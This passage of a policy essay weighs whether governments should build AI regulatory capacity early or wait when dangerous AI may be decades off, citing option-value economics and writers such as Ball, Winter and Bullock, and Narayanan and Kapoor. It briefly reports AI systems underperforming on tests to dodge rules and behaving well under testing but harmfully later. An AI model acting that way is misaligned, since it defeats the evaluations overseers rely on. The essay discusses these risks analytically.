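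Ord also argues that slow projects can be worthwhile even though AI may arrive before they pay off. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and that there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had. Similarly, an agency that needs five years to become useful loses only about a fifth of its expected value because it might be too late, and growth can easily outweigh that loss. When Ord met the researcher Allan Dafoe ten years before the essay, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice.

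A wide range of possible dates also means planning for a world that may have changed a great deal. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, a different core technology and double-digit unemployment. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. He concludes that people should be less keen on plans tailored to today's world. For a government, that favours general expertise and broad powers to collect information over an office designed around chatbots.

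The dates people call distant have changed too. Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years, and people who held them wanted to start preparing because preparation might take that long. Their opponents saw no sign of AGI within 30 years and called such work premature. Many people now described as having long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, the same range held earlier by those who wanted to start preparing.

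### Whether opposition grows with the industry

On the face of it, the longer a danger takes to appear, the more entrenched the technology can become, and the more people will have reason to fight new controls.

Some kinds of opposition last longer than others. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) listed 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and judged how easily each could be reversed. He rated the political influence of AI companies as reversible, but society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. If he is right, delay does more lasting damage by letting ordinary users and businesses come to depend on AI than by giving companies time to build lobbying power. That seems plausible, since a government can limit lobbying by law but can't easily persuade millions of people to give up a tool they use every day.

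Opposition need not keep growing, though. Ord imagines that a financial bubble could burst before 2035 and put some of today's leading companies out of business, and that public feeling about AI could become very strong if many people lose their jobs. A government might then find it easier to pass strict laws than it does now. The trend over ten years is probably towards more dependence, but over 40 years it is hard to predict.

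This mechanism also fits poorly with the conclusion about capacity. If opposition is weakest today, starting early helps most with the measures companies would fight hardest later, which are binding limits on what they may build. Building capacity meets much less resistance. Bullock even suggests that companies may come to want a competent regulator, because a sudden public demand for action could otherwise produce a clumsy one. Someone who worries mainly about entrenched interests therefore has a reason to go beyond building capacity, provided they know which limits to impose.

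### How early choices set the course

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) defines anticipatory governance as the capacity to steer a technology's path before infrastructure, financial obligations, organisational routines and labour-market arrangements lock it in. Laws about finished AI products come too late to prevent some of this lock-in, because by then companies have already built the data centres and signed the loans.

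AI chips are one example. Few factories make the advanced ones, and Barnett observes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A government that keeps track of new chips now will know where they are if it ever needs to control their use. If it waits until chips have spread widely, it may be unable to find them all.

Better algorithms also make it harder to control AI by restricting access to chips, because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. With the same type of chip and the same training time, one chip would be enough to train an equally capable model after about ten and a half years at the slowest rate and after less than three at the fastest.

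How quickly the window closes depends on the speed of AI progress, so those figures don't establish a fixed schedule. Rapid progress weakens control through chips and also brings the danger closer. If AI remains harmless for another 40 years, one likely reason will be that progress has slowed, in which case chips will stay useful as a point of control for longer. Governments therefore won't necessarily lose more options before a distant danger arrives than before a near one.

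The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a broader appeal to experience. It asks what people should do about a crisis that might be 25, 50, 100 or even 200 years away, and gives four examples of problems that earlier generations left to grow:

- climate change, where replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could now take decades
- the US federal debt, then $36 trillion
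- bacteria that resist almost all antibiotics
- unaffordable housing in major cities

The argument is only that basic precautions against sufficiently dire distant risks can still be worthwhile, even though such risks are harder to foresee and prevent. The examples support this modest claim less well than they seem to. In each case the problem built up year by year, and earlier action would have slowed it directly. A danger from AI systems that don't exist yet is not accumulating in the same way, although dependence on AI may be. People also remember ignored warnings better than preparations that turned out to be useless.

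When a danger is distant, early course setting has longer to produce benefits, but it is harder to tell which course is good. Ord's example is the US controls on exporting advanced chips to China. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, those controls may have backfired by giving China 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. The White House considered this when drafting them but was focused on shorter timelines. For a distant danger, the safer early choices are those that leave several directions open, such as recording where chips go.

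### Learning that has to happen in sequence

Extra funding can't always make up for a late start, because a regulator may have to learn one thing before it can attempt the next. Winter and Bullock propose such a sequence. Companies would first have to report how they manage risks. Once that system worked, auditors would check whether the companies' plans were adequate and whether the companies followed them. Agencies would meanwhile gain practice in handling confidential information, a skill that is hard to develop before they receive any.

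This seems right, but it is a weaker reason to begin decades ahead than it first appears. Ord was less certain of serial depth than of any other factor, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. A six-year sequence fits easily before a danger 40 years away. Distance gives a regulator time for more rounds of learning, but it also makes starting this year less urgent. Early lessons may also become outdated. Knowing how to test a 2026 chatbot probably won't be useful in 2060, though knowing how to protect a company's secrets probably will be.

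### When the case for intervention declines with time

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that in complex systems the case for regulating can get weaker as evidence of harm accumulates. Such systems have many interacting parts, so a small failure in one place can spread and grow. Kolt and colleagues compare this to a pandemic, in which closing a border is most effective before the virus has spread, when officials know least about it. Months later officials know far more, but closing the border may achieve little.

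The harm from delay can multiply over time, while the burden of acting early tends to grow steadily. If infections double every three days, a month's delay means about a thousand times as many cases, whereas closing the border a month sooner means roughly one extra month of closure. Kolt and colleagues think some AI failures could spread in a similar way, for example if a faulty system is connected to critical infrastructure. They want regulators to be ready to act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

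The argument applies only to harms that spread quickly. If one hospital's diagnostic software makes mistakes, they can still be corrected after waiting for better evidence. More importantly for distant risks, the case for intervention starts to decline only when something starts to spread. Closing a border ten years before a virus exists, for example, does no good. Complexity theory therefore gives little support to restricting AI decades before a danger appears, but it does support being able to act within days once the danger appears. The first of Kolt and colleagues' three requirements is that policymakers have the capacity and resources for early action on a large scale. They add that checking by hand may be too slow, so regulators may need automated oversight despite its faults.

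### Radical optionality

The most detailed programme for building capacity before writing rules is *Radical Optionality*, the essay that Winter and Bullock published in April 2026. It rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within the next ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
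- A technology with such large civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- The institutions to provide that oversight will take years to build, so society cannot wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid overregulating for now and prepare to regulate well if the need becomes clear. The table lists their main proposals and the burden each would place on AI companies, mostly as Winter and Bullock describe it.

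| Measure | Proposal | Cost to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and reporting | Companies publish their safety policies and send more sensitive information to a government agency | Very low |
| Audits | Government or independent auditors check safety plans and whether companies follow them | Fairly low, but higher than for reporting |
| Whistleblower protection | US federal law protects employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law | A few more frivolous lawsuits |
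| Information sharing | Governments exchange findings with allies, and antitrust guidance lets companies share safety information | Not significant |
| Flexible rules | Some duties apply only after a stated trigger, and agencies can update definitions | Depends on the rule |
| Model testing | Congress gives the US testing centre, CAISI, a firm legal basis and more money, and governments support independent testers | Low if testing stays voluntary |
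| Security | Government sets voluntary standards for protecting model weights and research secrets | Low, though federal contracts could require compliance |
| Hiring | Governments pay more, hire faster and keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies | None, since taxpayers pay |
| State laws | Congress does not block state AI laws before settling on a federal approach | Possible conflicts between state rules |

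The proposal for flexible definitions responds to the knowledge problem. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it much faster. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that letting agencies change definitions gives unelected officials more power, and they want elected politicians to supervise those officials. They left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because governments could abuse them.

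Winter and Bullock say the programme would put only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. Their best evidence is a reporting rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send the bureau one email every few months. No affected company objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes. This supports their claim as it applies to reporting, but the estimate leaves out the work of preparing each email's contents. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, so nobody learned its actual cost. Audits are a harder case, and Winter and Bullock concede that their cost stays low only if the requirements are well designed.

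Winter and Bullock's essay is "radical" mainly because it would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on keeping options open. They reason that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history would justify it. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the money could never be worth spending, but not to someone who would rather spend it in 20 years, when officials would know better what to buy. Winter and Bullock can rule out waiting only if the danger could come soon.

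*Radical Optionality* assumes that transformative AI could come fairly soon, and says its measures would be mostly redundant if progress stalled and transformative AI were clearly not on the horizon. Bullock, in his later summary, says the case is overwhelming for anyone who sees "even a small chance" of transformative AI, but he too assumes that it could come fairly soon. So the paper's argument does not rest on distance alone. A reader who puts the median date at 2060 but allows a 10% chance of arrival by 2036 can accept it, but one who is certain that nothing dangerous will happen before 2060 needs other reasons to build capacity early.

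The proposal to let states keep regulating AI depends least on when the danger arrives. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that, in its original form, would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock opposed the measure because Congress would have struggled to reverse it or replace it with a federal law. In 2023, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law. Avoiding such a ban requires no ongoing government spending, and it leaves states able to act whether the danger is five years away or fifty.

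### Measures that suit any timeline

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from November 2025, three authors of *AI 2027* joined Narayanan and Kapoor to set out what they agreed on. At the time, the three had median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that could do virtually everything people can do, only faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The two sides nevertheless agreed on several policies:

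- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures.
- Independent auditors should evaluate models during and after training.
- The law should give whistleblowers stronger protection and let independent researchers study models safely.
- Governments should build the technical expertise to follow and evaluate AI.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems.

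This agreement is good evidence that the policies don't depend on one view of the future. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about capacity from a different starting point, arguing that regulators with more expertise could cope better if many more companies began building advanced AI or if progress became harder to predict.

These policies suit many timelines partly because they are already useful. An auditor who finds a flaw in a current model helps its current users, whatever happens in 2060. This largely answers the objection about upkeep, since a testing institute that prevents harm every year is useful long before any distant emergency. Much of the case for these policies therefore doesn't depend on the risks being distant.

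The two groups agree less about policies with serious downsides. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies and 25% opponents. It says that when trade-offs are unavoidable, they would give less weight to extinction risk, while *AI 2027* would treat AI as possibly the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced. Both groups support audits and expert staff, which could help a government learn that a model was dangerous, but they might still disagree about whether to stop its release.

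## The argument that distance favours waiting

The further off a danger is, the more will change before it arrives. If dangerous AI is 40 years away, a government that legislates now knows less about it than it will later, and people may live with the law's mistakes for decades before it protects anyone. A government gains much less by waiting if the danger is two years away. Supporters of building capacity early mostly accept this argument when it is applied to prescriptive rules. Supporters of waiting also question whether early preparation is harmless.

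Some of its best advocates don't think the danger is distant. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that there was an 80 to 90% chance of general superintelligence within 20 years. He still considered most proposals for governing it premature. Someone who expects a longer wait can borrow his arguments, and most of them get stronger with distance. (Ball now has a commercial interest in the question. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he announced that he was joining the company to build a policy team.)

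### Nobody knows what to regulate

Ball thinks an early law could target the wrong problem, use the wrong tools and rely on the wrong institutions. Legislators might write rules against AI systems that escape human control, when the greater danger turns out to be a company worth $50 trillion. They might regulate every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, when they should be regulating companies. They might also create an agency that interest groups such as screenwriters or therapists capture and use to protect their jobs, which would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

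Mistaken early rules could make the real problem worse. Ball suspects that open models, whose weights are published, spread power more widely. If so, restricting them could help create a $50 trillion company. He also admits that open models may turn out to be terrible. Nobody knows yet, and an early rule might settle the policy before anyone finds out.

The history of the EU's AI Act gives some support to the argument for waiting. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht says that legislators first aimed mainly at finished AI systems. When general-purpose models became dominant, legislators added duties for those models, based partly on the computing power used in training. Developers then found that models did better if they computed for longer while answering, which a training threshold doesn't measure, and officials had to adjust again through a code of practice.

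Proposals from autumn 2026 have a similar difficulty. Some would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a pause would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. He isn't sure what a ban would prohibit without an enforceable definition.

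A misdirected rule can also teach people the wrong habits. In Pethokoukis and Howell's *Regulating AI* (2024), Bronwyn Howell recalls the rule that required a man with a flag to walk in front of each car. It addressed the danger of runaway horses, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag, so they were unprepared for fast cars once the flags were gone.

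The best reply is that people know enough for some measures and not for others. Ball himself makes exceptions for well-defined threats, such as the danger that future quantum computers will break today's encryption, and for transparency requirements and whistleblower protection, which would help in almost any future. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later, after new "reasoning" models had impressed him. He has also proposed regulating companies that spend more than a certain amount on research and development, which is a better tool than computing thresholds. Companies already track this spending carefully because it is tax-deductible, and the spending threshold would still work if they changed how they train models.

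Leicht doubts that measures of this kind can solve the largest problems, because a rule that ignores technical details can't address dangers that depend on them. He is also sceptical of conditional rules, which legislators pass now but apply only after a trigger, such as a model reaching a certain test score. A vague trigger leaves companies unsure whether the law applies to them, while a precise one lets them avoid the law by making a model underperform on the test.

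The argument for waiting counts mainly against prescriptive rules. It counts against regulatory capacity only when that capacity is narrow, as in an office whose staff only know how to measure training runs.

### Experiments on technologies that do not exist yet

A government can reduce some of its ignorance through experiments, which Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose in *The Science Fiction Science Method* as one way out of the Collingridge dilemma. Researchers put people in a simulation of a future technology, vary its features between groups, and measure what the participants think and do. Futures studies, an older field, relies mostly on experts imagining scenarios instead.

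From 2016, Rahwan and colleagues used the method to study how people wanted self-driving cars to behave when a crash was unavoidable. In the early studies, participants read short descriptions of accidents. They wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy cars that put their passengers first. A regulator could learn from this, before such cars went on sale, that a rule the public supported might discourage people from buying them. A later study, the Moral Machine experiment, showed people pictures of two possible outcomes and collected more than 40 million choices from around the world.

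Other researchers used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study cooperation between people and machines. In this game, each player gains by cheating in any one round, but both do better if they keep cooperating. People cooperated less with well-meaning machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. Some of this research seemed highly speculative until companies began using AI agents to deal with customers.

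Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not behave as real users will, and that the simulated future may never arrive. The method has two further limits when the danger is distant. First, when the crash studies began, several US states already allowed tests of self-driving cars on public roads, but nobody has a prototype of an AI system from 2060. Second, the experiments measure how people respond to abilities that the researchers have assumed. Such experiments might have given early warning of social media's effects on teenagers, but they can't show what future AI will be able to do or whether its developers will be able to control it.

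### Rules outlast the reasons for them

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that governments usually don't repeal laws based on wrong guesses, because statutes become entrenched. A bad rule can also spread. California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard, spreading the use of potentially toxic flame retardants. Dickinson and Frazier conclude that legislators are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that doing nothing may be best.

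Some effects of a rule can survive its repeal. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), an essay by a chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious, warns that rules for an immature technology limit its designers' choices, and that undoing the technical consequences may be harder than changing the law. Suppose a law required AI agents to get a person's approval before every purchase. Shops might build their payment systems around the approval step, which would then remain after the law ended. A sunset clause would do little to prevent this.

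Early rules may also protect the companies that already lead the market. Howell argues that compliance could cost so much that only wealthy companies could take part. Established firms can defend their interests, but the firms that might have replaced them can't lobby because they don't exist yet. The longer it takes for a danger to arrive, the more of these new firms a badly designed rule could keep out.

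Legislators can avoid some of this by designing laws better. Besides sunset clauses, Dickinson and Frazier recommend *sunrise clauses*, which delay a law until certain conditions hold, such as an agency having the expertise to enforce it. They would also require officials to review whether a law had reduced the harm it was meant to prevent, using measures chosen in advance. Ball's spending threshold would exempt most newcomers. But Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will use such provisions, because voters reward visible action more than patience.

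Early rules do not always hold a technology back. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that small drones spread rapidly in the United States after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for them in 2016. They worry about categories that are too broad, such as treating all AI in hiring as high-risk, whether it rejects applicants or only reads scanned forms, and they propose more flexible regulation to avoid this.

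Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on the common law, which judges develop case by case. A court can hold a company liable for a chatbot's defamatory statements or a defective autonomous machine without waiting for a new statute, and the lawsuit brings out facts about what went wrong. This approach suits harms with an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay. It works much less well for a catastrophe, because the case comes after the deaths and the damages could exceed everything the company owns. The technology can also become entrenched while judges wait for cases, so relying on the courts doesn't preserve every option.

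Entrenchment is again mostly a problem with prescriptive rules, although an agency can also outlive its purpose. Dickinson and Frazier think a government should have regulatory capacity before it legislates. If a law requires audits that no official can evaluate, companies produce paperwork and the public gets only the appearance of oversight.

### Governments use the powers they have

The most direct objection to capacity is that governments may misuse it. Bullock compares this libertarian worry to handing the government a hammer and promising that agencies won't start "hallucinating nails."

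Events in the United States in 2026 made this worry more credible. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a framework under which developers could volunteer unreleased models for assessment. It stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, so on paper it built capacity to assess models without creating a prescriptive rule for developers.

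Some observers immediately doubted that review would stay voluntary. Kristian Stout warned the same day, in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), that voluntary review could become de facto gatekeeping and give future administrations too much leverage over developers. Two days later, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that the section ruling out mandatory licensing also created the framework for it.

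Within weeks the government had influenced the release of two leading models. Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable because of security fears. OpenAI also appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Ball called the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

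This is good evidence that governments use new capacity once they have it. It doesn't prove that the administration was wrong, since its security fears may have been justified. Nor does it prove that the administration would have left the models alone without the order, since a president who wants to restrict an AI company has other powers, such as those in the Defense Production Act. A government without testers might use those powers with even less idea of whether a model is dangerous.

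Bullock's reply is similar. He can't promise that nobody will abuse new powers, but he argues that if rapid AI progress caused a surge in public demand for regulation, a government with capacity could respond in a competent, targeted way. Another safeguard is to separate the people who test models from those who can block them, and to make any restriction depend on a law that courts can review. Ball proposes a version of this separation in which, according to SmarterX's summary of his June essay, government-certified independent auditors would check whether each AI company follows its own published safety framework.

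The risk of misuse grows with distance. Over 40 years the United States will hold ten presidential elections, and every winner will inherit the powers that Congress creates now, though some powers are later rolled back. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) describes how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended the restrictions. By contrast, Americans accepted expanded government surveillance after a wave of dynamite terrorism.

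### Later regulators will know more

A regulator in 2050 will know which AI systems people built and probably have better tools for examining them. Ball adds that very capable AI could transform government by automating most of its technical work, so he sees little reason to extend ageing institutions now. He also thinks a government needs much more confidence in a prediction to impose it on millions of people than an individual needs to bet on it.

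Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can be worth waiting when further research could resolve an uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Nobody can resolve a 10% chance of nuclear war in the same way, because it depends on choices that people haven't made yet. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, in the same category as the asteroid. The true risk may be zero, and research might establish that. If so, restricting AI now to prevent such a catastrophe would be unnecessary.

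But the astronomers resolved the question because they had telescopes. Someone has to collect evidence about AI too. In 2024, Howell cited a Stanford count of only 123 harmful AI incidents in the previous year as a sign that existing safeguards worked. Counts like this can miss a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it contains only what journalists notice and choose to cover. A government that waits 25 years without collecting better evidence may not know much more than it does now.

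A government that waits won't necessarily get to use better tools either. Ball describes US agencies that have money left over from staff cuts but can't spend it on AI, because AI comes out of a separate information technology budget. Young staff use chatbots through their personal accounts to avoid the rules on public records. Unless agencies change these rules, they will probably struggle to use the tools of 2050 too.

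The evidence may also arrive too late. Leicht notes that governments can judge AI by its effects on jobs, growth and safety only if those effects build up gradually. A new technique could suddenly make models much more capable, and a government that waited for the quarterly economic figures would miss the period when its decisions mattered most. For this reason he opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws, even though he doesn't think anyone knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively.

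Expecting to know more later is a strong reason to postpone detailed rules but a weak reason to postpone collecting information. Ball's point about government does count against one kind of capacity, a large permanent agency organised around how officials work today.

### Distant harms draw attention from present ones

Legislators and AI specialists have limited time, and working on a danger in 2060 leaves them less of it to help someone whom a faulty benefits system has just cut off. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* expresses the worry that the "performance of concern" about AI is displacing practical work on its effects, and that an ambitious law gives people false comfort. Howell describes the rush to regulate as a safety valve for politicians under pressure to do something.

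Preventing a distant harm could sometimes make a present one worse. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if AI resembles earlier technologies, inequality, job losses in particular occupations, surveillance and concentrated power will matter more than a runaway superintelligence. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power.

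Supporters of early action can reply that many measures help with both present harms and distant risks. Ball's example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Preventing such cases takes much the same technical work as stopping a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, because in both cases the developer must detect dangerous use and make the model respond safely. An office that receives incident reports can also learn about both kinds of harm.

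Despite this reply, the objection applies to measures that help only with distant dangers, whether those measures are rules or capacity. A government with 20 expert testers, for example, has to decide what they test. The further off a danger is, the stronger the case for giving present harms priority, since later testers will have time to study the distant danger.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Waiting works only if there is time to respond once the evidence arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there might be. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but most benefits and risks come from using AI, and people and organisations change slowly.

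For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factories gained little until their owners rearranged them around production lines and trained workers differently. AI has similar limits. The program AlphaZero mastered a board game after only a few hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers had to learn on real roads without killing people. Much of what organisations know isn't written down, so each industry has to go through a similar process of learning in practice.

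Slow adoption would also expose dangerous systems early. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. The example is less reassuring about a system that behaves well during tests but causes harm later. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. If detection fails, however, slow adoption could just give people more time to come to trust the system.

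Narayanan and Kapoor don't conclude that governments should do nothing. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) stresses that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. But they reject policies based on estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because no record of similar events or precise model supports the numbers. They also think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

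One of Narayanan and Kapoor's main aims is to reduce uncertainty. Governments could fund research into how criminals actually use AI, monitor its use and failures, and tell researchers what kinds of evidence would be useful. Their other aim is *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Email filters, for example, stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI model wrote them, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with *nonproliferation*, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. Nonproliferation fails if someone leaks a model's weights, but email filters would still work after such a leak.

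Much of this programme would build regulatory capacity. Narayanan and Kapoor list policies that would help whatever happens, including more technical expertise in government, incident reporting and early warning systems. They also cautiously support spreading AI through open models, while admitting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. That readiness has limited value for open models, since nobody can recall published weights.

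Kapoor and Narayanan have developed their position since 2025. Thompson (2026) challenged the claim that AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that he accepts their account of slow effects on jobs but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government powers. They respond that such powers have serious drawbacks and tend to expand. They also point out that their argument about misuse never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. The argument depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers, and on how well society prepares.

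That preparation needs a competent state, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US federal government has done little of it. They expect that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience will be forced into harsher and less effective measures later. This is close to the argument for building capacity early, although Kapoor and Narayanan are two of the best-known sceptics of drastic intervention.

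Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more explicit about what would change their minds. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation, STABL, that will measure progress towards it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues still expect human institutions to limit the pace of change, but now say those institutions need serious reform.

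### Watching closely and acting quickly

Of the writers who favour waiting, Dickinson and Frazier come closest to recommending that governments do nothing. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, prof serious opposes rules for speculative harms just as firmly, but wants considerable investment in the ability to notice harm and stop it. Engineers already work under safety rules, some with criminal penalties, and prof serious accepts these because they address failures with a credible technical basis. Rules based on conjecture, prof serious argues, can block the experiments that would test it, which preserves the uncertainty used to justify the rules.

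The essay proposes an observatory staffed by technical experts. It would have access to data on how people use AI, receive reports of incidents and near misses, and give people affected by AI a way to report problems. It would have a direct route to bodies that could quickly order changes to a system or restrict a particular use. Evidence from tests and near misses could justify action before anyone was hurt, and the findings would gradually inform permanent regulation.

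This approach meets most of the objections to early rules, but it requires more law than it might seem to. Companies might not share data or report near misses unless required by law, and the bodies that act on the observatory's findings need legal powers before the emergency starts. Those powers bring back the worry about the hammer. The approach also works best for harms that start small. If a company were about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, the observatory would have to make its case from test results alone, because it would be too late to recall the model by the time anyone misused it.

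## Economic models of acting now or waiting

Since the 1970s, economists have built models of when to act on an uncertain danger, mostly for environmental policy. These models let people compare the losses from a mistaken early rule with the losses from a late one in the same units. Most deal with a danger that could arrive at any time, so they need some adjustment before they apply to a distant one.

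### The value of keeping a choice open

*Option value* is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam worth 20. Left alone, the valley will turn out to be worth 0 or 30, with equal probability. Its expected worth is 15, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the dam.

Now suppose the government can wait until it learns what the valley is worth. It will build the dam if the valley is worth 0 and keep the valley if it is worth 30, which gives 25 on average. That is 5 more than building now, so waiting is better if the delay costs less than 5. The gain depends on the flood being permanent, because if the government could restore the valley for free, it could build now and change its mind later.

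Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published this idea in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) applies their result to pollution. If a pollutant never goes away and nobody knows how much damage it will do, society should emit less of it now.

This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep options open, and it partly answers Croy's objection that Collingridge doesn't say how much to give up for flexibility. In the valley, flexibility is worth 5. But calculating that value requires probabilities, which Collingridge thought nobody could supply early in a technology's life.

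### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

Both a policy and the damage it is meant to prevent can be irreversible. If a power company installs equipment to clean its smoke and the smoke turns out to be harmless, the company can't get its money back. This *sunk cost* is a reason to wait. But when damage is lasting, every year of delay adds harm that nobody can undo, which is a reason to act early. Pindyck calls the lasting damage that an early policy prevents a *sunk benefit*.

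Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result depends on leaving out the sunk costs of the policy. Pindyck describes a model by Charles Kolstad in which faster learning is a reason to pollute less at first if the policy has no sunk costs. If the policy does have sunk costs, uncertainty can favour either more or less pollution.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives the example of a government that can stop a source of pollution for $2 billion. The expected benefit is $2.5 billion, so ordinary analysis favours acting now. But in ten years the government will learn whether each ton of the pollutant does $10 or $30 of damage a year. The two are equally likely, and the policy is worth its cost only if the damage is $30 a ton.

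Acting now gives up the chance to postpone spending the $2 billion and perhaps never spend it, a chance worth $1.330 billion. It also prevents some pollution, a benefit worth $1.243 billion. Waiting is therefore better by $0.087 billion, but small changes to the example can reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Better choice | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | $0.087 billion |
| The pollutant decays by 1% a year instead of 2% | Act now | $0.162 billion |
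| The damage will turn out to be $0 or $40 a ton | Wait | $0.506 billion |
| The government can recover 90% of the policy's cost in year ten | Act now | $0.098 billion |

The wider range of damage, $0 or $40, has the same average as before but makes waiting more attractive. If the news in year ten is bad, the government will have the policy in place from then on whether or not it waited. The advantage of waiting is that it avoids wasting $2 billion if the news is good. Pindyck calls this the "good news principle". It counts against the view that great uncertainty about AI is in itself a reason to regulate now.

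The principle works only if the government can still act cheaply after learning that the risk is serious. Pindyck's example assumes that the policy will cost $2 billion in year ten, the same as today. The control problem is that such costs rise over time. If the policy cost $2.26 billion by then, only 13% more, acting now would be just as good as waiting. The example also leaves out the possibility of a catastrophe during the ten years.

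The recoverable policy resembles a law with a sunset clause. Being able to end a policy helps only if ending it saves enough money. In Pindyck's example, the government would never reverse the policy if it could recover less than 62.5% of the cost, and acting now is better than waiting only if it could recover more than about 75%. A sunset clause on an annual reporting duty could save enough, since most of the cost comes from future reports. It would help much less with a rule that makes companies rebuild their systems in the first year.

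Pindyck also lets the government choose how much pollution to cut, with each further ton costing more than the last. Waiting is still better if the first ton costs $4,000 to eliminate, but acting now is better by $76 million if it costs $1,000. A cheap first step can therefore be worth taking early even when a larger step is not, which strengthens the case for building regulatory capacity first.

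### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

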